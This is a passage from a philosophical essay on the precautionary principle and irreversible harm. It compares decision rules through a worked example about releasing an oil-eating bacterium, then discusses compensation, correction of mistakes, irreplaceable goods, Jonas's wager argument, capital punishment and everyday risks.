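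Ordinary expected value is enough to support Principle 15. If no test were possible, the regulator should prefer the ban to release once the chance of harm passed 100/1100, or about 9%. An official who insisted on full certainty before banning the bacterium would release it even at a 50% chance of harm, for an average loss of 450. A mistaken release loses ten times as much as a mistaken ban, so it makes sense to ban on much weaker evidence than proof. Sunstein (2002, *The Paralyzing Principle*) criticizes stronger versions of the principle but calls this modest idea sensible.

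The choice is harder when nobody can say whether p is 1% or 60%, since release is best at 1% and a ban is best at 60%. An old proposal is to treat the possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to favour any of them. If the possibilities are harm and no harm, the test would be worth 10 and the regulator would choose it. But the answer depends on how people divide up the possibilities. If the regulator lists two possible harms separately, killing plankton and killing seabirds, there are three possibilities and the chance of harm becomes two-thirds. The test is then worth −10 and the ban is best, although nobody has learned anything new about the bacterium.

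Maximin avoids this problem because it uses no probabilities. The regulator compares each option's worst outcome (−1000, −50 and 0) and chooses the ban. The regulator only needs to rank the outcomes, not assign them numbers. But this rule ignores everything people would give up under the ban. If the test offered a gain of 70,000 and a possible loss of 1, maximin would still require the ban.

Minimax regret takes lost benefits into account. The regret of an outcome is how far it falls short of the best result any option would have achieved in the same circumstances. If the bacterium is benign, the ban has a regret of 100, because release would have gained 100. If it is harmful, the test has a regret of 50, because the test loses 50 and the ban would have lost nothing. A regulator following this rule chooses the option whose greatest possible regret is smallest, which is the staged test. Unlike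 maximin, the rule requires a numerical measure of how much better one outcome is than another.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson in which maximin and minimax regret conflict over whether to treat a lake that seems to be dying. Iron acetate might save the lake but would do some harm to animals that drink the water. Some scientists think the treatment will save the lake, some think the lake will recover anyway, and others think it will die whatever anyone does. Hansson counts the death of the lake as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5. The worst result of treatment is −17, with the lake dead and the animals harmed, and the worst result of doing nothing is −12, so maximin favours doing nothing. But the greatest regret from treatment is 5, if the treatment proves useless, and the greatest regret from doing nothing is 7, if treatment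 would have saved the lake, so minimax regret favours treatment.

Hansson thinks that precaution means avoiding the worst case, so for him maximin gives the precautionary answer. Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives weight to forgone benefits and can support a protective measure that may not work. The lake example favours Chisholm and Clarke, at least as a matter of ordinary language, since few people would call it precautionary to let a lake die because treating it might fail.

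But minimax regret has its own defect, which is that adding an option nobody would choose can change which of the others is best. Suppose someone proposes a programme of defences against bacteria of this kind, which would lose 200 if they are benign and gain 60 if they are harmful, because wild relatives carry the same danger. The programme's greatest regret is 300, so the regulator rejects it. But it raises the best possible result in the harmful case from 0 to 60. This increases the test's greatest regret to 110 while the ban's stays at 100, so the regulator switches from the test to the ban.

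People often know roughly, but not exactly, how likely harm is. Suppose experts agree only that the chance of harm lies between 1% and 20%. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed working out each option's average for every probability in the range and choosing the option whose lowest average is highest. The lowest average is −120 for release, 46 for the test and 0 for the ban, so the regulator chooses the test. If the range ran from 1% to 70%, the test's lowest average would be −14 and the regulator would choose the ban. This rule uses more of the evidence than maximin, but in this example the choice depends on the top of the range, so an expert who wants a ban need only persuade colleagues to raise that limit far enough.

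### When maximin is reasonable

Ignoring possible gains is sometimes clearly a mistake. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an option that yields 7 or 6 with one that yields 15 or 5. Maximin favours the first, although it gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. The choice would make sense only if the difference between 5 and 6 were especially important, as it would be for someone who needs 6 units of food to survive.

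The philosopher Stephen Gardiner built a limited precautionary principle on cases of that kind. He took the conditions from John Rawls, who had used maximin to argue for principles of justice. In Gardiner's 2006 statement of this core precautionary principle, people should follow maximin when:

- they cannot know the probabilities of the outcomes, or have only very insecure estimates;
- they care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
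- the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes;
- the outcomes under consideration are realistic.

In the bacterium case, these conditions give a more limited answer than maximin alone. The loss of 1000 from release may well be unacceptable, and a society with other ways to clean up oil may care little about gaining 100. If release and a ban were the only choices, Gardiner's core principle would favour the ban. But maximin also rejects the staged test, whose worst outcome is a loss of 50, which may be quite bearable. If so, the conditions do not hold for the full set of options, and the principle gives no reason to prefer the ban to the test. It would give one if the 50 stood for something like the extinction of a fish found only in that bay, which people believed no amount of money could make up for.

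Gardiner's main application is climate change. In *Ethics and Global Climate Change*, Gardiner (2004) argued that some of the predicted outcomes were catastrophic and that nobody knew the probability of abrupt climate change. To show that people should care little about the gains from continued pollution, he used the widely accepted estimate that stabilising emissions would cost about 2% of world production. He also quoted the economist Thomas Schelling's calculation that a permanent 2% loss would delay the doubling of Americans' income per head from 2060 to 2062.

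Becoming twice as rich two years sooner is a good example of a gain that people could do without. The argument is less persuasive for a country where growth still determines how many children survive. Gardiner reports that almost all philosophers writing on the subject think poorer countries should be free to increase their emissions for the foreseeable future, and one plausible reason is that the gains matter more there. Whether people "care little" about a gain therefore depends on which people we mean, and a world average can hide the differences between them.

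Gardiner replies that many critics of precaution dispute only whether his conditions hold, which leaves the principle itself untouched. This is fair as a point of logic, but it also shows how much the principle depends on those conditions. Judging that an outcome is "unacceptable" and that the gains from risking it are slight comes close to judging that people should avoid it. Maximin adds only that they may do so without knowing the odds.

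*There is no core to precaution* (2009) rejects Gardiner's claim that his principle matches our intuitions about central cases. As an alternative, it offers a few precautionary practices from navigation, and argues that no single scale ranks such practices as weaker or stronger. Gardiner's own example of buying insurance gives some support to this criticism. People insure their houses against fire even when the odds are well known, so ignorance of the odds cannot be what makes insurance prudent. They insure because they could not bear the loss and can easily spare the premium. Gardiner has identified one good reason for precaution, but cautious people also keep reserves, go slowly and leave themselves room to turn, without needing a maximin rule.

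### Paying for an option and insuring against catastrophe

Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, separates two reasons for precaution that the wording of Principle 15 combines. Under his Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who lack information about the size or likelihood of an irreversible harm should pay for an option to prevent it later. The staged test is such an option. By testing first, the regulator gives up 30 if the bacterium is benign, but can still prevent the larger loss if the test goes badly. This is the reasoning behind quasi-option value, and it has the same limits.

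Sunstein's Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle calls for special precautions against the worst scenarios when catastrophe is possible. He gives three reasons. People sometimes underestimate how much a small chance of an enormous loss matters, even in an ordinary expected value calculation. Politicians tend to delay measures whose costs come now and whose benefits arrive long after they have left office. And sometimes nobody can assign probabilities to the worst cases.

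The first two of these reasons correct mistakes, so they justify only as much precaution as a careful calculation would recommend. Only the third could justify more. In the valley example, making the possible loss ten times larger left the value of waiting unchanged, so an option-based principle cannot explain why a vast loss deserves more caution than a moderate one. The catastrophe principle can explain this, and it applies even to harm from which society would eventually recover.

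In the *Cambridge Journal of Economics*, the economist Jonathan Aldred objected to basing precaution on option value, arguing that it misdescribes both uncertainty and irreversibility. The valley example illustrates the problem with uncertainty, because the analyst had to know the possible later values and their odds. Under deep uncertainty, nobody knows the odds, and there may be outcomes that nobody has thought of.

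This problem has a partial answer. Waiting in the valley is better than developing at once whenever the chance of good news is below 75%, so a government could decide to wait without knowing whether the chance was 20% or 60%. But it would still need the three payoffs, 15, 40 and −60, to calculate the 75% threshold, and it couldn't do so if a possible loss were unknown. Option reasoning therefore works better with rough probabilities than with an incomplete list of outcomes.

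Aldred's objection about irreversibility overlaps with Sunstein's own distinction between losing flexibility and losing something unique. Putting a price on keeping an option open treats the permanent loss as one more cost, which a big enough gain could outweigh. Aldred later interpreted Gardiner's condition about caring little for gains in terms of incommensurability. On this view, some outcomes are so bad that no gain can make up for them, and people should choose a modest gain that rules them out.

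Aldred's view captures what many people feel about extinction, but it rules out too much if it applies to risks of any size. People accept a tiny risk of being killed whenever they drive to a restaurant. If no gain could outweigh a chance of death, they would have to stay at home for life, which they would think odd. Aldred's view needs a limit below which people may disregard a risk, so his version of precaution depends heavily on the requirement that threats be realistic.

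### The objection that precaution forbids everything

The best-known criticism of the precautionary principle is that it forbids every available course of action. Nuclear power carries a risk of serious accidents, but a country that gives it up may burn more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate. If a risk of grave harm is enough to rule out an activity, the principle forbids both nuclear power and replacing it with coal. The bacterium raises the same problem, because an untreated oil spill could destroy a fishery. Sunstein concludes that the stronger versions of the principle are paralysing because they rule out regulation, inaction and everything in between.

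Sunstein also explains why so few people notice this. They apply the principle to some risks and overlook others, so it seems to give clear guidance, but that guidance depends on which risks they happened to notice. For example, a regulator who worries about a new drug's side effects may forget the patients who will die waiting for it. People overlook some risks because they give more weight to losing what they have than to missing a gain, fear whatever has been in the news, and tend to assume that nature is harmless.

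This objection succeeds against any rule that treats every conceivable grave harm as a reason for prohibition, but it has less force against rules that limit which harms or evidence count. Sunstein replies by reserving precaution for irreversible and catastrophic risks and counting such risks on both sides of a decision. That removes many contradictions, since most competing risks are neither irreversible nor catastrophic. But when both courses threaten permanent loss, Sunstein has to return to comparing the size and likelihood of the losses, which is the problem the rule was meant to solve.

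Gardiner's conditions avoid contradiction in another way. They require maximin to guarantee an acceptable minimum, which is impossible when every option could end in disaster, so the core principle does not apply then. This answers the charge of incoherence, but it leaves people without guidance in some of the hardest cases, and the principle covers fewer decisions than many supporters of precaution would like.

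The philosopher Daniel Steel asks regulators first to state which harm and what degree of evidence will trigger precaution, and then to check the proposed precaution for consistency and efficiency. A precaution is consistent if the same version of the precautionary principle does not also rule it out. Efficiency means preferring, among consistent precautions, those with less harmful side effects.

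Suppose that banning the bacterium could leave a spill to do damage of 600, that releasing it could cause harm of 1000, and that regulators have equally good evidence for both. The staged test still risks only 50. If the principle rules out any option that could cause a loss above 500, it rules out both release and the ban but allows the test, so regulators are not paralyzed. Critics who say regulators must choose between recklessness and prohibition often leave out intermediate options like this one.

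If no test is possible, the regulator can restore consistency by raising the limit to, say, 800, so that the ban falls within it and release does not. But a regulator who keeps raising the limit until one option qualifies is choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome, as maximin does. Steel's approach can differ from maximin when the evidence is stronger for one harm than for the other. If biologists have observed the bacterium killing plankton, but the ruin of the fishery is only a guess, requiring observed effects would rule out release and permit the ban.

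The efficiency test also does not always settle the choice between precautions. In the original table, with the limit kept at 500, both the staged test and the ban pass. If the bacterium is benign, the staged test loses 30 in benefits and the ban loses 100. If it is harmful, the staged test leads to a loss of 50 and the ban to none. Which precaution has the smaller loss depends on whether the bacterium is harmful, so the regulator still needs some view of the odds or has to fall back on minimax regret. Steel's requirements are best understood as checks that expose a badly chosen precaution, since they will not always select the right one.

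Steel also rejects the complaint that the weaker versions are trivial. A rule against using uncertainty as an excuse would be trivial if nobody used the excuse, but the history of asbestos suggests that people have often used it.

### Which worst cases count

Any rule based on worst outcomes depends on which outcomes someone chooses to list. In the original table, the worst result of the ban was 0. If someone adds an untreated spill that costs 1,200, which both release and the test would protect against, the ban has the worst outcome of all, and a regulator following maximin chooses the test. Someone who wants the ban back can then add the possibility that the bacterium escapes from the closed bay and costs 2,000. Neither person has to show that the new outcome is likely, because maximin ignores likelihood.

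The "catastrophe principle", as Manson called it, holds that any possible catastrophe justifies a remedy. He objected that, for all anyone knows, any remedy might itself lead to catastrophe in the long run, so the principle also counts against the remedy. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster observes that scholars of precaution, despite their other disagreements, seem to agree that a threat justifies precaution only if it is a realistic possibility. They still have to explain how people can tell realistic possibilities from far-fetched ones without knowing the probabilities.

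One rule, proposed by David Resnik, is to take reasonable measures against threats that are both serious and plausible. He calls a threat plausible if scientific arguments support it, for example because it fits what scientists already know, explains the evidence or resembles something that has happened before. He distinguishes this from probability, since a threat can be plausible even if we think it will almost certainly never occur. On this standard, the bacterium's escape is plausible if it can survive in open water and storms sometimes breach the barriers around the bay. The claim that it will adapt to life on dry land is not plausible unless someone can describe how that might happen.

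Resnik's standard makes it harder to invent worst cases, because anyone who proposes one has to give a mechanism. It leaves open how strong the scientific case must be. For a regulator who can use expected value, the strength required depends on the stakes. If the harm from release is L, release is better than the staged test only if the chance of harm is below 30/(L − 20). That threshold is the 3% found earlier for a loss of 1000, and about 0.003% for a loss of a million. With a loss of a million, a fixed threshold of 1% would ignore some risks more than 300 times the acceptable level.

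But if the threshold keeps falling as the stakes rise, anyone can win the argument by naming a still larger disaster. Nobody can reliably tell a chance of one in a billion from one in a trillion, so the result would depend on a made-up number. This is a good reason to require a credible mechanism before the stakes enter the calculation. Once a credible mechanism has been shown, the size of the possible loss should affect how much further evidence people demand.

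A threshold can also fail if people apply it to each scenario separately. Suppose the bacterium could escape by a hundred routes, each with a 0.1% chance, and at most one of them will occur. The chance of escape is then 10%, although each route alone falls below a threshold of 1%. Regulators should therefore group all the ways the bacterium could escape, and ask whether an escape by any of them is a realistic outcome.

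Some writers would give more weight to evidence of danger than to evidence of safety. The philosopher Hans Jonas similarly advised people to heed gloomy forecasts over hopeful ones. John Harris and Søren Holm objected that anyone who systematically discounts evidence on one side will end up with distorted beliefs, which may do more harm than good over time. A common reply is that a scientist who wants to know the truth should treat the evidence evenly, while a regulator who wants to prevent harm may act on a weaker case. This reply works if the regulator first accepts a fair estimate of the danger and then acts on less than proof. Acting on less than proof can be reasonable because, in the earlier table, a mistaken release is ten times as bad as a mistaken ban. A regulator who also exaggerated the estimate would count the same reason for caution twice.

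Science can describe a mechanism and sometimes estimate a range, but it cannot determine which losses are unacceptable or how much evidence is enough to restrict somebody's activity. *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle* (Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar) treats precaution as a political matter partly for this reason, and grounds it in what contemporary societies wish to avoid. The Wingspread statement calls for an open and democratic process that includes the people who may be affected. Such a process gives a neighbour of the closed bay a say in the decision, but not people who will be born after an escape. A society's wishes may not protect those people either, since it might well wish to avoid only the harms it expects to suffer itself.

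## Why irreversible harm may create a duty to others

The owner of the valley had no self-interested reason to wait, because the loss of 60 would fall on the villagers downstream. If it fell on him, developing too early would be a mistake about his own interests, and nobody else could complain. As it is, the villagers can complain that he had no right to risk what was theirs. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, argues that a risk always involves somebody who takes it, runs it or imposes it on others. Someone hoping to make a fortune may take risks with his own life that he may not take with another person's.

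This gives the villagers a complaint about any serious harm, even if it is reversible. To justify special care about irreversible harm, one has to show that permanence strengthens their complaint or rules out a reply the owner could otherwise have given. Philosophers have looked for such a reason in the duties to repair harm and correct mistakes, the value of particular things, and limits on what anyone may gamble with.

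### The offer to pay afterwards

People who impose risks often defend themselves by promising to make good any damage. Robert Nozick gave this defence its best-known form in 1974. He was worried that if people have a right not to have risks imposed on them, almost every activity would need the consent of everyone it might harm. His solution was to let people go ahead if they commit themselves in advance to compensating the victims in full, so that nobody ends up worse off than if the activity had never taken place. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, notes that people often treat compensation as a necessary part of what justifies useful but risky activities. If it is necessary, an argument about irreparable harm follows:

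1. People may expose others to a serious risk without their consent only if they are able and willing to make up for any harm that results.
2. Nobody can make up for an irreparable harm.
3. Therefore, people may not expose others to a serious risk of irreparable harm without their consent.

Hayenhjelm (2018), in *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, looks for a principle that would rule out the large-scale risks behind past catastrophes without halting desirable progress. She proposes two versions. One forbids risking a harm that is irreparable in principle because it would permanently remove a whole kind of thing. A logging company would break this rule if it risked killing the last stand of a rare tree species, but not if it risked killing only one of the trees. The other covers harms that people can repair but not compensate for, and forbids risking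 more of such harm than anyone could realistically repair. For instance, if a region's crews can clean a hundred kilometres of coast, a shipping company should not risk a spill that would foul a thousand.

Both versions are narrower than the simple argument. The limit based on realistic repair also changes with a society's abilities, so better clean-up equipment could make a larger risk permissible. Hayenhjelm thinks reparability has some advantages as a test when people are uncertain about both the facts and the morality of a risk. One advantage may be that a regulator can often tell whether a loss is repairable without knowing how likely it is.

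The first premise is the weak point. Hayenhjelm, in *Compensation as Moral Repair and as Moral Justification for Risks*, argues that willingness to pay compensation does not justify imposing a risk, even when the harm is reparable. In her example, Olsson steals Anderson's bicycle, and a new bicycle makes up for the loss but not for the theft itself. If payment were enough, a bully could keep violating someone's rights as long as he paid each time, and compensation would become what the philosopher Peter Railton called a price for pursuing one's own ends. Hayenhjelm believes compensation can right a past wrong if it expresses real regret and an intention not to repeat the act. But nobody can sincerely express that about a risk he still plans to impose.

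The argument's first premise is that the ability to repair a harm is necessary to justify risking it, not that it is enough. So it matters that nobody can promise to pay for irreparable harm, even if such a promise never justifies a risk by itself. A factory owner who risks polluting a river needs some further reason for doing so, even if he can clean it. The people downstream could reasonably demand both that reason and the ability to clean the river, and an owner who cannot clean it fails to meet the second demand.

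The argument applies to irreparable harm, which is not always the same as irreversible harm. If a company permanently floods a farmer's field and pays him enough to buy another he likes just as well, the loss is irreversible, but the company has made up for it.

### What remains owed when compensation is impossible

It would be strange if a wrongdoer owed less because the harm he did was irreparable, and Karhu's *Non-Compensable Harms* starts from this puzzle. If Jones wrongfully breaks Smith's finger, he owes Smith compensation for the medical bills, pain and lost wages. If he kills Smith instead, he cannot compensate him, and nobody has a duty to do the impossible. If Smith also has no family or friends, and there are no courts, Jones seems to have escaped an expensive obligation by doing something far worse.

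The philosopher Saul Smilansky thought such cases paradoxical, and reluctantly gave up the principle that a wrongdoer's obligations grow with the harm he does. Karhu keeps that principle but rejects the assumption that the wrongdoer has obligations only to the victim. He argues that someone who wrongfully harms another acquires a duty to do good in the world at large, in proportion to the part of the harm that nobody can compensate.

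Karhu reasons that Jones harms Smith by killing him and also makes the world worse. Jones has a duty to make up for each as far as he can. Someone who fully compensates a victim fulfills both duties at once, because making the victim whole also undoes the damage to the world. When compensation is impossible, the duty to the world remains. This also explains why Jones may not leave Smith with a broken finger and give the money to charity instead, since Smith has a separate claim that good done elsewhere cannot satisfy.

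Others might say that Jones ought to suffer or repent. Karhu replies that if Jones spent several years helping the poor and came to enjoy it, few people would think he had failed in his duty. A duty to feel remorse would excuse those incapable of it, such as a racist murderer whose only regret is not having killed more people.

One objection is that a rich murderer could settle his debt cheaply, because by some estimates a donation of several thousand pounds can save a life in a very poor country. Karhu answers that the low price reflects an unfair distribution of wealth, and that ordinary compensation is also easier for the rich. The problem is therefore not peculiar to his account. Still, a month's salary seems too little to settle a killing, and the killer probably owes something that an equal amount of good elsewhere does not cover.

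Karhu's account concerns what people owe after a wrong, so it does not by itself establish which risks they should avoid. It does counter the view that people owe nothing for harm they cannot repair. But it cannot support Nozick's defence of imposing risks, because Jones's good deeds benefit strangers. A company whose plant might kill a villager cannot justify that risk to her merely by promising to save a life on another continent.

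### Courts and irreparable harm

Judges face a similar choice between stopping an act and making somebody pay for it later. An injunction, a court order to do or not do something, usually restricts the defendant's freedom more than a duty to pay damages would, which is one reason to keep injunctions for cases where money would not serve the claimant as well. *Comparative notes on injunction and wrongful risk taking* (van Boom, 2010) describes how a court that stops wrongful risk-taking before harm occurs turns a later claim for compensation into a duty not to impose the risk. If the court refuses to step in, the law of damages works as a tax on wrongful behaviour, and anybody who can afford the tax may carry on.

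This is the repair argument in legal form. Sunstein also notes that outsiders may never know whether what people can do about a loss is enough, which gives courts a separate reason to act early. For example, if a judge cannot tell what an ancient wood means to the village beside it, she cannot set the right damages after the landowner has felled it, even if some sum would satisfy the villagers. Stopping the felling until trial spares her from guessing.

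In Canada, an applicant who shows irreparable harm must also show that there is a serious question to be tried and that the balance of convenience favours an injunction, as Crerar explains in *"The Death of the Irreparable Injury Rule" in Canada*. The court therefore also weighs the landowner's losses from the delay. Crerar criticises the irreparable harm requirement because judges have given it so many meanings that it has confused the case law. The parallel supports a duty to take irreparable harm seriously before acting, but gives less support to a rule that such harm always outweighs the burden of preventing it.

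### Acting on better knowledge

People who impose risks on others act on beliefs that may be wrong. When they discover that their mistake has harmed someone else, they ought to put it right, and they ought not to make themselves unable to do so. For example, a man who has to repay his neighbour on Friday may not gamble the money away on Thursday and then claim that he has no duty to pay because he can't. Someone who causes irreversible harm by mistake puts himself in much the same position, since nothing he learns later will enable him to restore what he destroyed. It follows that, other things being equal, people have a duty not to risk irreversibly harming others by mistake, or at least to check much more carefully first.

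The victims also lose the ability to respond. If the valley's owner could remove his development, villagers who found their wells failing could sue him, bargain with him or vote for a government that would make him remove it. If he cannot remove it, they learn what they have lost but cannot make him undo it. An economist would count the value of learning as part of a total, so a large enough gain to the owner could outweigh it. Under the correction argument, the villagers have their own claim to remain able to act on what they learn.

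In *Irreversible loss*, Spiekermann (2022) gives three reasons for trying to avoid some irreversible losses. One is the prudential reason that people should keep their options open under uncertainty. This becomes a reason for a duty when the options belong to somebody else. In a 2019 talk, *Irreversible Losses*, Spiekermann extended the point from uncertainty about facts to uncertainty about values. Nobody knows which ideas of a good life people will live by in the distant future. A generation that sees a marsh only as a source of mosquitoes may understand its biology perfectly, drain it, and still be wrong about whether it was worth keeping.

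This is the only one of the four arguments that depends on irreversibility itself. Even if the owner could pay the villagers enough to satisfy them, he could not correct the mistake. But the argument also applies to mistakes of omission. A regulator who wrongly keeps a drug off the market cannot later bring back the patients who died without it, so she too has a duty to check carefully before she refuses.

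### Execution and lost years

The death penalty is a useful test case, because a state that executes an innocent man cannot release him when it learns the truth. A post on the Blog of the APA, *May We Execute Even the Worst Murderers* (2024), argues that such a mistake involves two wrongs, because the state punishes someone unjustly and also violates a principle that it should be able to remedy its errors. On this view, even if punishing someone too much and punishing him too little are equally unjust, a mistaken execution is worse than a mistaken life sentence. The post notes the reply that the state could execute people only when it is sure of their guilt and has good reasons to be sure. That would reduce the number of mistakes, but the argument still applies wherever courts can be wrong.

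The philosopher Michael Davis raised a harder objection in 1984, arguing that execution is no less revocable than prison. Yost (2011) sets out Davis's reasoning in *The Irrevocability of Capital Punishment*. If a punishment is revocable only when the state can put the person back exactly as he was, then neither execution nor a month in prison is revocable, since no one can return the month. Anyone who rejects execution on this ground would have to reject prison too.

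Davis therefore uses a weaker test that he calls substantial revocability. A state meets it by doing everything in its power to compensate the person it punished, as long as the compensation is far from negligible, or by doing enough that the person would say the punishment had been worth it. A state can meet this test for prisoners, and Davis thinks it can for dead people too, because some of their interests outlive them. In Yost's example, a father who is dying of an incurable disease is working two factory jobs so that his daughter can go to college when the state executes him for a murder he did not commit. The state later clears his name in every news outlet and pays the daughter a million dollars. He might well have chosen that outcome over the remainder of his life.

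Yost is willing to grant that the father has received compensation, although philosophers dispute whether anyone can benefit the dead. But he replies that undoing a wrongful punishment takes more than compensation. If a state paid an innocent prisoner generously but kept him in his cell, nobody would say that it had revoked the sentence. The state must also stop the unjust treatment and give him back control over his life, by which Yost means the freedom to direct his actions towards his own aims. One purpose of a legitimate legal system is to protect that control, so the state owes its return to everyone it has wrongly punished. The state cannot return it to someone who has died.

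Suppose a court wrongly convicts a man at 30 who would live to 70 if not executed, and new evidence clears him 20 years later. If he has been in prison, Davis is right that the state can't give him back those 20 years, but he can walk out and use the 20 that remain. He wouldn't have those remaining years if the state had executed him at 35.

This difference survives Davis's objection, but it is less sharp than Yost suggests. If the prisoner dies of a heart attack at 49, the evidence comes too late for him as well. Prison preserves a chance of correction that shrinks each year, whereas execution ends it on a date the state chooses. Davis himself accepts a modest argument of this kind, that fallible people should, other things being equal, avoid a penalty that makes them less likely to be able to correct their errors. Other punishments can also end the chance of correction. Yost allows that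 long solitary confinement combined with torture may damage a prisoner's mind so badly that he can never again direct his own life, and Yost would count that punishment as irrevocable too.

For other harms, this suggests that the duty to avoid an uncorrectable mistake grows with how much of the future the mistake would close off and how likely someone is to discover it in time to use the discovery.

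### Things that no substitute can replace

If a beetle species is useless and people have nothing left to learn about it, they can't later discover that letting it die out was a mistake. Anyone who still thinks that wrong must base their view on the value of the beetle itself.

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a reason of this sort in *Rescuing Conservatism*, an essay published in a 2012 collection. He argued that people have a reason to keep a particular valuable thing even when they could replace it with something somewhat better. Someone who cares only about the total amount of value should be happy to destroy a good painting if that would allow a slightly better one to exist. Cohen thought that such a person treats valuable things as mere containers for value. He also described a more personal reason to keep a thing, which is that people cherish it for its place in their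 own lives. A large enough improvement can outweigh either reason. Cohen did not extend his conservatism to unjust institutions.

Cohen's view also implies that a loss is harder to repair. Hayenhjelm cites it to explain why a victim may reasonably prefer what he had to an equally good replacement. In her example, someone breaks a cup that was the owner's only reminder of a beloved grandfather. A new cup would restore only the use of a cup. The original is irreplaceable, but the person who broke it might still repair the loss by searching for a rare cup to the owner's taste and for some other memento of the grandfather.

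In *History, Value, and Irreplaceability* (2013), the philosopher Erich Hatala Matthes questioned how much irreplaceability explains the value of historical objects. He argued that they are valuable because they connect people with the past, and that they are irreplaceable only in some cases. If a family owns two letters that a great-grandmother wrote on the same day, either may provide that connection, so one might replace the other, but each would still be worth keeping. On this view, a loss is more final when there is no substitute, but there is a reason to prevent it even when there is one.

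The argument from irreplaceable goods starts from the claim that some things matter as the particular things they are, so no substitute has the same value. Destroying such a thing permanently deprives others of that value, and people therefore ought to take special care not to destroy it. This conclusion follows easily when the irreplaceable thing is a person, because others owe the duty to her. It is less certain for a painting or a beetle. Cohen shows that people have a reason to preserve valuable things, but an art collector who burns his own Rembrandt may act against that reason without breaking a duty to anyone in particular.

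Spiekermann's second reason for avoiding irreversible loss narrows this gap. He argues that people have reason to care whether some goods are preserved after they die. If so, someone who destroys such a good damages a project many others share, and those others can object on their own behalf. Spiekermann also points out in his talk that filling in a local pond may be as irreversible as losing the Great Barrier Reef, yet far fewer people would mind. Permanence alone cannot explain the difference, so the argument needs an account of which goods are worth preserving and for whom.

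### Staking what belongs to others

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that modern technology had made older ethics inadequate, because people could now affect the whole planet far into the future. His central imperative was to act so that the effects of one's action are compatible with the permanence of genuine human life on earth. He supported it partly by comparing action under uncertainty to a wager.

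A gambler may stake only what belongs to him. Jonas recognised that nobody could follow this rule strictly, since almost everything people do affects others. He therefore allowed that people may sometimes stake part of what others have, and that a statesman may risk even more to save a nation from destruction. But nobody may stake everything that others have merely to make life better. Humanity's continued existence is the clearest example of something no individual or generation owns, so no one may wager it for the sake of progress.

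This led Jonas to give the worse forecast priority over the better one. If experts disagree about whether a technology could end human life, people should act as though the gloomy experts were right. He gave several reasons:

- People can live without the highest good, but not with the greatest evil.
- Large ventures have many ways to go wrong and few to go right.
- Evolution works in small steps and can survive its errors, whereas technology takes large steps that leave little time for correction.

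The last of these is a version of the correction argument.

Harris and Holm object that such a rule distorts people's beliefs, but this objection is weaker if Jonas meant it as a rule for action, which seems the better reading. In practice the rule then resembles maximin, and it too must be limited to realistic threats. It also gives no answer when the worst forecasts for acting and not acting are equally bad. For example, if a system for deflecting asteroids could itself cause a disaster, people would be risking humanity whether they built it or not.

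It is also unclear how much the wager argument depends on irreversibility. A clerk who bets with money from his employer's till does wrong even if he wins and puts it all back, so the rule against staking other people's property also covers reversible losses. Permanence matters to the argument only because Jonas had to relax the rule to make ordinary life possible, and then needed a limit on the exceptions. He set that limit at losses that are both total and final, so his argument barely applies to a smaller permanent loss, such as the extinction of one beetle species.

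Jonas described this duty as a responsibility to the idea of humanity, rather than to particular future individuals, who would never exist to complain if humanity died out. Spiekermann's remaining reason is similar but more cautious. He suggests that present generations may have duties to later ones to avoid some irreversible losses, but says a theory of such duties is difficult to work out.

### Severity and permanence

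A sceptic can accept all these examples and still hold the deflationary view that permanence matters only because it makes a loss bigger.

Testing this requires comparing losses of equal total size. Suppose a company's plant might damage a bay where a man fishes for a living. In one possible accident, he would lose 100 a year for 10 years, and then the fish would return. In another, he would lose 25 a year for the remaining 40 years of his life. Each loss comes to 1,000 if later years count as much as earlier ones. The permanent loss isn't obviously worse. Many people would prefer it because a small loss every year is easier to live with than a decade of near ruin.

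Under the repair argument, the two accidents are equivalent as long as money can make up for either. If the fisherman would gladly accept 1,000, the company can meet his claim in both cases. Under the correction argument, the recoverable loss seems preferable, since a biologist might find a way to bring the fish back after 5 years and save the fisherman 500. But if there was a real chance of this, the expected losses were never equal, and the sceptic can include that chance in the calculation, as economists do with quasi-option value. So the sceptic is right that permanence doesn't make a loss worse once people have fully counted its size, including what they might have learned.

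The sceptic has not shown that duties depend only on the size of the loss. In Hansson's example, a chemical plant has a dangerous gas leak. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas and expose each of 10,000 neighbours to a 0.1% chance of death. Sending the repairman would cause an average of 0.9 deaths, and releasing the gas would cause an average of 10. Hansson thinks that a rational manager may still refuse to send him, because doing so would be unfair to him and infringe his rights. If Hansson is right, a duty to one person can require more than keeping the total expected loss low.

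Irreparability affects duties by limiting which justifications are available for imposing a risk. Suppose the second accident would instead kill the fisherman's daughter, and an economist somehow valued this loss at 1,000 as well. The company could justify the risk to his fish by pointing to a fund that would pay him. It could not justify the risk to his daughter this way, whatever number the economist used, and would need another kind of justification, such as consent or a share in the benefits of the risk.

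The sceptic is largely right to doubt that irreversibility measures how bad things are, but mostly wrong about whether irreparability limits what people may do to each other. Irreversibility still matters to duty in its own right because it prevents people from correcting a mistake. It is also often a sign that a harm is irreparable, though not always, as the flooded field shows.

### Driving and other everyday risks

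If people had a strict duty never to expose others to a risk of irreparable harm, nobody could drive to work, since any driver might kill a pedestrian. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) explains, a right against every action that raises one's chance of death would make human society impossible. Requiring everyone's actual consent would be no better, because any resident could veto all the traffic in town or a neighbour's coal fire.

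One solution is to set a threshold, so that people have a right against a risk only when its probability is high enough. Nozick objected that this fits badly with the idea of rights. Stealing a penny violates the owner's rights as surely as stealing a fortune, so if a small harm counts, it is hard to see why a small chance of harm should not. Hansson accepts that a slight chance of a great harm may differ morally from a slight harm, but he finds no basis in theories of rights for deciding where to set the threshold.

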